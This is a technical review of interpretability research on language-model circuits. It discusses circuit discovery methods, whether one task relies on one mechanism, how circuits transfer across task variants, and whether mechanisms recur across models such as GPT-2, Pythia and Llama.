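Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports the task in several ways during normal operation, not only when damage activates a backup. One of their results fits this conclusion poorly. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model preferred the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the edges outside it are turned off. A search that can choose among more than 30,000 edges may find a circuit that performs the task but that the model doesn't rely on.

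That weakens the claim about how GPT-2 normally works, but both circuits still passed the tests, so the problem with the tests remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites other evidence of parallel mechanisms from Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the same answer at once when the model reasons step by step.

Méloux and colleagues note that not everyone needs a unique explanation. Any circuit that lets someone predict or control a behaviour may be enough if that is their only goal. But a class-level explanation is a claim that the model reaches its output by particular steps, and showing that a circuit is sufficient for the task doesn't establish that claim.

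### Do the same parts recur, and only for this task?

The tests so far compare a circuit with the model over a whole dataset. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also ask whether the circuit consists of the same parts from one example to the next (consistency) and whether those parts matter more for this task than for others (specificity).

They studied six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a school science test called ARC. The five models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. They found circuits on 1,000 examples of each task and tested them on 200 others. They worked at two levels of detail, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP (the method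 Arora and colleagues used to trace neurons).

Li and Subramani don't average the scores. They find a separate circuit C(i) for each example i, made of the top 10% of units, and let the examples vote. The task circuit S(P) contains every unit that appears in at least P percent of the examples' circuits. Consistency is then

Reuse@P = average over examples of ( number of units in both S(P) and C(i) ) / ( number of units in C(i) )

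Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, c}. At P = 50%, the task circuit is {a, b}. It covers all of the first two circuits and half of the third, so Reuse@50% is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 83%.

To measure a circuit's importance, which they call necessity, they set its units to zero and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing random units of the same number and type. They express the difference as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. For specificity, they subtract the average damage that the other five tasks' circuits do to a task from the damage that the task's own circuit does. A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the other circuits do. At P = 50%, the results were:

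| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur across examples but are hardly specific to their task, while neuron circuits are much more specific but few of their neurons recur. Reuse of both components and neurons falls when a unit must appear in a larger share of the examples' circuits. When a unit had to appear in every circuit, component reuse still averaged 38.5% under EAP-IG, while neuron reuse was already close to zero at P = 85%. The pattern held when the researchers replaced activity with averages instead of zeros.

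The high reuse of components is less impressive than it sounds. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a circuit made of 10% of the components has 24 of them. In the addition circuits found with EAP-IG, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so these circuits were almost certain to recur. They were also unlikely to be specific to addition, since removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would ruin its performance on almost any task. In the Llama models, addition circuits included every MLP block but also many attention heads.

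Logic and addition were exceptions to the main pattern. The logic task had high component reuse, but its circuits had little causal importance, so reused components aren't necessarily important. Addition was the only task with task-specific components. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit that weren't in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the equivalent components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

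These results weaken the case for treating overlap between circuits as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm, as earlier studies had done. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions. Seventeen components of Llama 3.2 3B appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

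The scoring method affected which parts a circuit contained more than the task did. Component circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined parts on average. Circuits for the same task shared only 23% when one was found with EAP-IG and the other with RelP.

Overlap between two circuits also fails to predict whether one can perform the other's task. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 small on each other's tasks. A circuit for naming categories (diamonds are gems) reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming the country of a capital city, but the capital-city circuit reached only 0.2 on naming categories, even though overlap is the same in both directions.

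### Why the choice of unit matters

A unit between a whole block and a single neuron might be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features as such a unit in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits and were almost exactly as specific, but their mean reuse was only 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%.

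On IOI, removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features reduced the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from one sentence to the next. A circuit containing only the shared features would therefore be consistent across examples but omit the features that determine the answer.

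The mechanism for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku can seem general or particular depending on the level of detail. The model uses a lookup feature for "6 + 9" to compute 36+59 and one for "7 + 8" to compute 47+38. If both features belong to the same MLP block, reuse is complete when we count blocks, but there is no overlap when we count features. Both descriptions are correct, but only the feature-level one identifies what the model looked up, and it doesn't extend to other sums as the block-level one does.

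One can also describe the two sums by role, as lookups in a table of last digits. This description covers both sums but is still specific to addition. Wang and colleagues' groups of heads are roles of this kind, which is partly why their account is easier to understand than a list of a thousand edges. But knowing a role isn't enough to predict which units will fill it on a new input, so a researcher can't test it just by removing a fixed set of parts. Low reuse among neurons or features could mean that the model follows one procedure that draws on different stored entries, or that it uses different procedures for different inputs.

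## Whether one task has one mechanism

A circuit averaged over a dataset explains the model only if the model handles every input in the dataset the same way. Three studies from 2026 tested this assumption and appear to disagree. One traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found distinct families of circuits within a single task. Another found that circuits for one version of a task often fail on other versions. The third found circuits that looked different but did the same job.

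### Families of prompts within IOI

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which traces a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model. It identifies which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. Unlike query circuits, it needs no comparison prompt.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the fixed matrix in a head's attention score into channels. Channel k measures how far the query stream points in one direction, u(k), and how far the key stream points in another, v(k), then multiplies the two by a fixed strength σ(k):

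score = sum over k of ( x(query) · u(k) ) × σ(k) × ( v(k) · x(key) )

Each stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so each of those components contributes separately to every channel. Franco and colleagues call one component's contribution to one channel a signal.

Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary". ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on that percentage and removes them, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold, say 20%. If removing the first signal leaves 50% and removing the second leaves 10%, those two signals become edges in the circuit. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works upstream, repeating this procedure. In GPT-2 small, the average IOI circuit had 85 nodes and 154 edges. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block's signal, so parts of the explanation stop at MLP blocks.

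The researchers applied the method to up to 3,000 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, keeping the prompts that the model answered correctly. The prompts had 15 different wordings and two name orders:

- Mary-first: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- John-first: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The answer to both is "Mary". The researchers then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording.

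The two name orders shared much of the circuit in GPT-2 small. The most important difference was at head 9.9, one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. Its incoming signals arrived at the same word in both orders but pointed in roughly opposite directions. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them and judged how well they fit.

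Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses distinct mechanisms for the two name orders, but the signals alone don't establish this. Wang and colleagues had found that the signal that makes the name movers avoid "John" mostly encodes a position. John is the second name in one kind of prompt and the first in the other, so a single rule, "avoid the name in the repeated position", would also produce contrasting signals, and the two families could reflect two values of one variable.

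An early abstract of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* stated that no model has a single circuit for IOI, but the version accepted at ICML, a machine learning conference, states only that the circuits form clusters with distinct mechanisms for identifying the name. The accepted version also adds a study of IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language. Circuits for different languages used the same components but often different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this comparison covers only six pairs of languages.

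### One circuit for two tasks

If a dataset does contain two mechanisms, the standard procedure may not reveal it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao deliberately mixed tasks that a model handles differently. One mixture combined addition, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity binding, in which the prompt places objects in lettered boxes (medicine in D, a rose in C) and the model must name what one of the boxes contains. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on each task separately:

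| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, yet the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit made for it. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for everything in the dataset.

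Averaging scores over a mixture of two tasks tends to keep the edges important to each. An edge that matters for only one task keeps half its average score in the mixture, which is usually enough to rank it above edges that matter for neither. Of the edges in this mixed circuit, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

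Mixing doesn't always have this result. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP, the circuit for the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly failed to capture entity binding. But the main result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG. It also held when they measured edges in GPT-2 small by direct patching, which doesn't depend on gradients. A highly faithful circuit may therefore contain two mechanisms, even ones that have little to do with each other.

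### 136 pairs of task variants

Nobody would mistake addition and entity binding for one task. To look for the same problem inside single tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They changed one thing at a time, such as the number of people in an IOI sentence, the phrasing of a sum, or which of eight boxes the prompt asked about. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, the shortfall is

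shortfall(i→j) = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than random variation would explain. To estimate that variation, they repeatedly redrew the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's score on its own variant changed. The median allowance for random variation was 5.6 percentage points.

Across three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), the results were:

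| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals are better evidence about that task than about language models in general. The addition pairs come only from Llama, the one model that solved the sums reliably.

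Rai and colleagues regard the seven cases where each circuit failed on the other's inputs as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of these cases, one for each of the three models, involve replacing the names in IOI with labels, as in "Person X and Person Y went to the store". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

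Some of the other failures are less convincing. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 0.96 on questions about the third. This transfer counts as a failure because the third box's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. The allowance for random variation also covers only the choice of test prompts, not how much a circuit would change if the researchers found it again from new examples. Circuits found on separate halves of one variant shared only 58% of their combined edges, so small shortfalls may not be caused by differences between the variants.

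Large shortfalls are harder to dismiss. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of their combined edges, and those for the first and eighth shared 41%. This gradual change is hard to describe as two separate mechanisms because there is no obvious point at which to divide them.

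### Reading a transfer table

The two name orders that divide the circuits in Franco and colleagues' study are also one of the 136 pairs. For GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues report these faithfulness scores:

| | Tested on Mary-first | Tested on John-first |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found on Mary-first | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Circuit found on John-first | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Comparing scores within a column keeps the test prompts the same. On Mary-first prompts, the John-first circuit scores 0.55, which is 0.04 less than the prompts' own circuit (0.59). On John-first prompts, the Mary-first circuit scores 0.52, which is 0.33 less than the prompts' own circuit (0.85). So only the John-first circuit transfers. Reading across the top row would hide this, because the Mary-first circuit isn't very faithful even on its own prompts and loses only 0.07 on the others.

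Direct patching found better circuits but showed the same pattern. The Mary-first circuit scored 0.87 on its own prompts and 0.54 on John-first ones. The John-first circuit scored 0.93 and 0.94, so it did better than the Mary-first circuit even on Mary-first prompts.

This is a one-way transfer, the outcome for 86 of the 136 pairs, and it has at least three possible explanations:

- The model uses the same mechanism for both orders but needs some additional steps when John comes first.
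- The model uses two mechanisms that overlap, and the John-first circuit happens to contain enough of both, like the circuit for addition and entity binding.
- The Mary-first circuit is simply a worse circuit, because the discovery method missed edges that both orders need.

Rai and colleagues mention the first two. Their results for Llama suggest that the third also occurs. The Mary-first circuit scored 0.85 on both name orders, while the John-first circuit scored 1.01 on Mary-first prompts and 0.99 on John-first prompts. On John-first prompts, the Mary-first circuit scored 0.14 lower than the John-first circuit, well beyond random variation. But it did no worse on them than on the prompts it came from, so it doesn't look specialised.

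In GPT-2 small, the drop from 0.87 to 0.54 is a better sign of a real difference. One could test this by keeping only the edges that the two circuits share and running them on Mary-first prompts. If the shared edges are enough, the first explanation becomes more likely. If they aren't, the two circuits probably reach the answer by partly different routes. Even then, one would have to remove each route from the full model to find out which one the model normally uses.

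### Grouping the examples before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose adding one step to the usual procedure: sort the examples into groups first, then find a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every example, without averaging.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record which edges are in it.
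3. Compress each record to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar examples.
4. Run an existing circuit-discovery method on each group.

The grouping separated different tasks very well. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of IOI and sequence prompts produced seven groups, none of which contained examples of both tasks. Circuits found on one task's groups did well on that task and scored close to zero on almost all prompts from the other. When the researchers divided the same examples at random, every group's circuit handled both tasks.

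Results within single tasks were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method put the two variants mostly into different groups. The circuits from those groups clearly divided the work in four of the seven cases, compared with two for random groups. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had to specify the number of groups for these tests because choosing it automatically produced too many. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test about where mechanisms differ.

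That caution matters because the method assumes that examples with different important edges may involve different mechanisms, and the third study gives a reason to doubt this.

### Copying rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the first five again. The model had to copy the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed all four. They obtained 75 circuits, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three independent sets of examples per condition.

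They used ACDC, which goes through a model's edges and removes each edge if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and in every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands. These results suggested some specialisation, but the difference in overlap was small. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

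The researchers then tested whether each band's edges did anything special for that band. They took the edges common to all five conditions as a core, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

In Pythia-1.4B, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own word-frequency band and by 0.733 on the other bands, or 97% as much. This ratio was lowest, at 81%, in the smallest model, which often failed at the task anyway. Random edges barely raised accuracy. Edges that seemed to be specific to rare words therefore helped nearly as much with common ones, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization.

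ACDC can produce different circuits for the same task even if the full model uses the same routes on every prompt. Suppose a model has two routes to the same answer, and either is enough. If ACDC tests the first route while the second is intact, it removes the first, and the second then becomes essential. A slight difference in scores could lead ACDC to keep the first route and remove the second instead.

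How much of the circuit is shared depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in to count as shared. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges present in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But in the four larger models, the edges present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that this stricter set lost. This fits the idea that ACDC picks among interchangeable routes.

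Transfer was still uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but only 71.7% in the other direction. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, because larger circuits contain more of the edges that smaller ones use. In a second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was again high, at 94–99%, but rarer words didn't have systematically larger circuits, and the direction of the imbalance reversed in four of the five models. These results are another reason not to treat one-way transfer as evidence of a different mechanism, although Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their circuits the same share of the model's edges.

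In a test that didn't depend on circuits, the team also took the residual stream at the last word of one prompt and put it into a run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. This is good evidence that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence that the model finds the answer the same way, because the swap worked best late in the network, when most of the computation was over.

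### A control with two known mechanisms

High transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt, as in the main experiment, or ignore the prompt's earlier words and give an answer from a table it had memorised during training.

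They trained ten such models, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLP blocks did the opposite. The researchers then ran their usual procedure on the six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of combined edges in common | 79% | 21% |
| Transfer | 0.999 (accuracy relative to the original examples) | −0.06 (transfer efficiency) |

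The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms. But the control is an easy case, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks, which is about as clear a division as a transformer allows. The tests might still miss two procedures that use the same heads in different ways.

### How coarse tests inflate scores

Transfer tests can also overstate how well a shared circuit works if they keep more edges than the discovery method selected. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, so if a head has 50 outgoing edges and the method selected one, the test keeps all 50. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this test with a stricter one that keeps only the selected edges. For the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy was higher under the looser test by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85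 in Pythia-1.4B, where it rose from about 0.12 to 0.97.

The coarse test could also make nearly any two circuits appear interchangeable, because circuits with different edges often include the same components. This overlap can't explain the disagreement between the two transfer studies, because Rai and colleagues also removed the edges outside their circuits.

### What the three studies agree on

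The clearest way to compare the findings is to look at two cases from one model, with the same discovery method and circuit size. Rai and colleagues found these results in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Variants | Share of combined edges in common | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Addition in symbols and in words | 35% | 0.03 |
| IOI with names and with letter labels | 38% | 0.14 |

The addition circuits overlap slightly less than the IOI circuits, yet each works almost as well in the other's place, while neither IOI circuit can replace the other. The amount of overlap would not have predicted which pair would transfer. The study that argues for several mechanisms within a task therefore also contains an example of what Bayat Makou and colleagues found, that different structure doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. The mixture of addition and entity binding shows that a single faithful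 circuit doesn't prove there is one mechanism either.

The remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't alter what a model must do to copy a word. Changing the name order, or asking about the eighth box instead of the first, changes which positions hold the relevant information. A model may well process common and rare words in the same way but be less uniform across positions.

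The two studies also measured success differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly counted right answers, while Rai and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference a circuit preserved. A circuit that reduces the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.8 preserves only about half of it but may still rank the right answer first. The same transfer could therefore succeed by one measure and fail by the other.

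Neither transfer study can settle the claim about head 9.9, because both tested only whether an edge was present, while Franco and colleagues looked at what passes along it. Two prompts can use identical edges to carry different signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for differences between features inside a component, or between the positions at which the model uses an edge. Addition raises the same problem. A circuit of whole components could transfer perfectly from 36+59 to 47+38 even though the model looks up a different entry for each sum. Whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on whether the explanation is about the lookup procedure or the entries.

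## What it means for two models to have the same mechanism

The universality hypothesis is the claim that mechanisms recur across models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues stated it in *Zoom In* (2020) as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They studied image-recognition networks and offered the hypothesis as one of three speculative claims. They had seen a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several networks. They called this evidence anecdotal but suspected the hypothesis was true.

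They also said that stronger evidence would require researchers to characterise several features carefully and show that the same features form in many models. Correlated activity isn't enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to show that similar weights connect the features in each model.

If the universality hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could catalogue features once, in a kind of periodic table, and look them up in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year".

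### One circuit or one family of circuits

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the hypothesis in two. If P is a population of models trained in similar ways, the two versions are:

- Strong universality: there is one circuit that every model in P uses.
- Weak universality: there is a family of circuits, F, and every model in P uses some member of F.

Under strong universality, explaining one model explains them all. If universality is only weak, a researcher may know the possible mechanisms but still has to examine each new model to see which it uses. Chughtai and colleagues found weak universality in small networks trained on modular addition and related tasks.

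The weak form is more informative when F is smaller. The claim rules out many circuits when F has only two or three members. But if F contains every circuit that could do the task, the claim is true of any model that can do the task, and we learn nothing from it.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

Both versions assume that we can recognise the same circuit in two models. We can't do this by matching head numbers, because a layer adds up its heads' outputs, and the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping all the weights of heads 1 and 2 changes their numbers but leaves the model's outputs the same. One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which have 479,001,600 possible orders, and all of them give the same model. The neurons in an MLP block can be reordered in the same way.

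Layer numbers are easier to compare across models because layers run in sequence. But models of different sizes can have different numbers of layers. Pythia-14M has 6 and Pythia-410M has 24, so layer 3 of one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

Comparing two models weight by weight therefore fails, as Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*. Comparing outputs can miss differences on untested inputs. When the researchers trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9, measures that used only ordinary pictures did not detect the change. Their own measure is calculated from the weights but is unaffected by reordering. It equals 1 only if two models compute the same function on every possible input, apart from a positive scaling factor.

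This measure works only for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual nonlinear steps. It also compares functions, so two models that always produced the same outputs through different steps would score 1.

Another option is to search the second model for the closest match. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained between 5 and 50 copies of each of 26 small transformer designs, changing only the seed. For each head, they looked in the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention patterns. In one eight-layer design, the best matches averaged a similarity of 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5.

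Part of that difference may come from the matching. Heads in early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads did, so almost any of them would have been a good match. A high similarity score is therefore convincing only if it is well above the score for two heads that do different jobs.

### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns. Trott then asks what we should expect if someone retrains the model with a different seed. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because no two brains are identical, so they compare cells by their genes, connections, development, shape and firing rate. Trott proposes five such "axes of correspondence" for language models.

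For heads that attend to the previous token, sample claims might be:

| Axis | Sample claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Removing these heads makes every model worse at continuing repeated text | In some model, removing them does no more harm than removing random heads |
| Position | They form in the middle third of the layers | In some model, they form in the last layer |
| Development | They appear in the first 2% of training | In some model, they appear halfway through |
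| Relation to other parts | The heads that continue repeated text read from them | In some model, cutting that connection changes nothing |
| Configuration in weight space | After correcting for order, their weights are more alike across models than those of heads with different jobs | Their weights are no more alike than those of any two heads |

Two mechanisms can match on some axes and not on others. Trott regards function as the most important axis, and it is hard to see how two circuits could "do the same thing" without sharing a function. But for a universal explanation, the relations between parts matter at least as much as function, because the explanation is a claim about steps. A functional test measures what happens when a part is missing, and removing either of two mechanisms that work by different steps may cause the same damage.

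The configurational axis is the least developed. Researchers have compared induction heads, which continue repeated text, on the other four axes, but Trott knows of no study that has examined the configurational axis even for them.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on previous-token heads in Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, with nine seeds of each. Trott ran English stories through various checkpoints of these models (copies saved at different stages of training) and measured each head's average attention to the token just before the current one.

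In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged between about steps 512 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. In larger models, this attention appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

Trott also correlated the models' trajectories over training. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The narrow range of starting times is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated.

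Position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and position varied more between model sizes than between seeds. Layers 3 and 4 are the middle two of six, so at least for this size, these heads form near the middle across seeds, though not always in layer 3.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern in attention heads that help determine a word's meaning. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the clue that the lamb is food. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the largest changes in this attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

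This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the clue always came right before the ambiguous word. A plain previous-token head would also attend to it, so the two studies may partly be measuring the same heads. Moving the clue further away showed that the heads in the main release of Pythia-14M were sensitive to its position.

Trott's study measured only where heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output. The study supports a claim about when a certain attention pattern develops, but leaves open whether the heads have the same function in all 36 models.

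### Which models a claim is about

Thirty-six models is a large sample for this field, but it's a sample of Pythia models. Whether it says anything about language models in general depends on what the researchers varied:

- New seeds test whether a mechanism depends on the random starting weights.
- New sizes test whether it depends on how much capacity the model has.
- New training data tests whether it depends on one collection of text.
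- New model families test all of these at once, along with differences in design and tokenizer, so a failure doesn't identify the cause.

Two models can pass one test for having the same mechanism and fail another. Training details that hardly affect performance can still affect whether mechanisms recur. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with two optimizers, Adam and AdamW, the latter of which keeps weights from growing too large. The models usually predicted text about equally well, but in the deeper models, attention heads recurred more reliably across random seeds with AdamW. A claim about "GPT-2-style models" should therefore specify how they were trained.

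Models that share data or design also aren't independent evidence. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people from one village, and they estimate how many independent people the sample is worth:

effective sample size = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) × r )

Here n is the total number of models, m is the number in each related group, and r is how similar the models within a group are. If r were 0.9 (an invented value), 36 models from one family would count as 36 / 32.5, or about 1.1 independent models. Nine models from each of four unrelated families would count as 36 / 8.2, or about 4.4. Studying more Pythia seeds would therefore make us more confident about Pythia but hardly more confident about language models in general.

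*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides evidence that model families differ in mechanism. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification (IOI). They made variants of each model by altering attention heads outside its IOI circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They checked whether the model's internal activity was closer to its own variant's than to another model's, allowing for a linear translation between them. Two models score 1, meaning they are indistinguishable, if a model's own variant is closer only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

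Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average between families was 0.13. Someone who found one mechanism for IOI in every Pythia model would have been wrong to expect it in GPT-2. The scores compare activity, so differences in training text could also lower them. However, earlier studies of the circuits themselves had also found a difference between the families.

### Same algorithm, different parts

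Whether two models share a mechanism also depends on how finely we describe it. Here are two imaginary models that both compute 36+59:

| Level of description | Model A | Model B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Adds two-digit numbers correctly | Adds two-digit numbers correctly | Yes |
| Plan | Combines a rough size with a last digit | Combines a rough size with a last digit | Yes |
| Method for the last digit | Looks up "6 + 9" in a table | Adds angles on a ten-mark clock | No |
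| Parts | MLP blocks in layers 8 and 9 | MLP block in layer 14 | No |

Strong universality could hold for the plan while only weak universality holds for the last digit, where models draw on a family of two methods. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits within one transformer to this biological phenomenon.

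Sun and Toneva's score can reflect such partial agreement. To test it on known algorithms, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting or comparing. They made 100 transformers from each program, with varied sizes and weights. Transformers built from the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. Two models can therefore both sort the list without running the same program.

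Both levels are valid, but evidence for a claim at one may not support a claim at the other. For example, two models could respond identically when a researcher disables the last-digit path, which supports the claim that they share a plan, even if they compute the last digit by different methods.

### When a description fits every model

Sun and Toneva prove that any two models with the same outputs on a task share at least one description. The proof uses a description with a single step, which turns the input into the output. So if researchers can choose any level of description, "the same mechanism" means only "the same behaviour", and universality is trivially true of all models that can do the task.

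More detailed descriptions can be trivial too, if the rule connecting them to the network is flexible enough. Researchers often test an algorithm by learning a map from a model's activity to the algorithm's variables, then changing a variable through the map and checking whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, some map fits one to the other. Their maps passed this test perfectly for an IOI algorithm in language models with random weights. If maps this flexible are allowed, every model would have the "same mechanism", trained or not.

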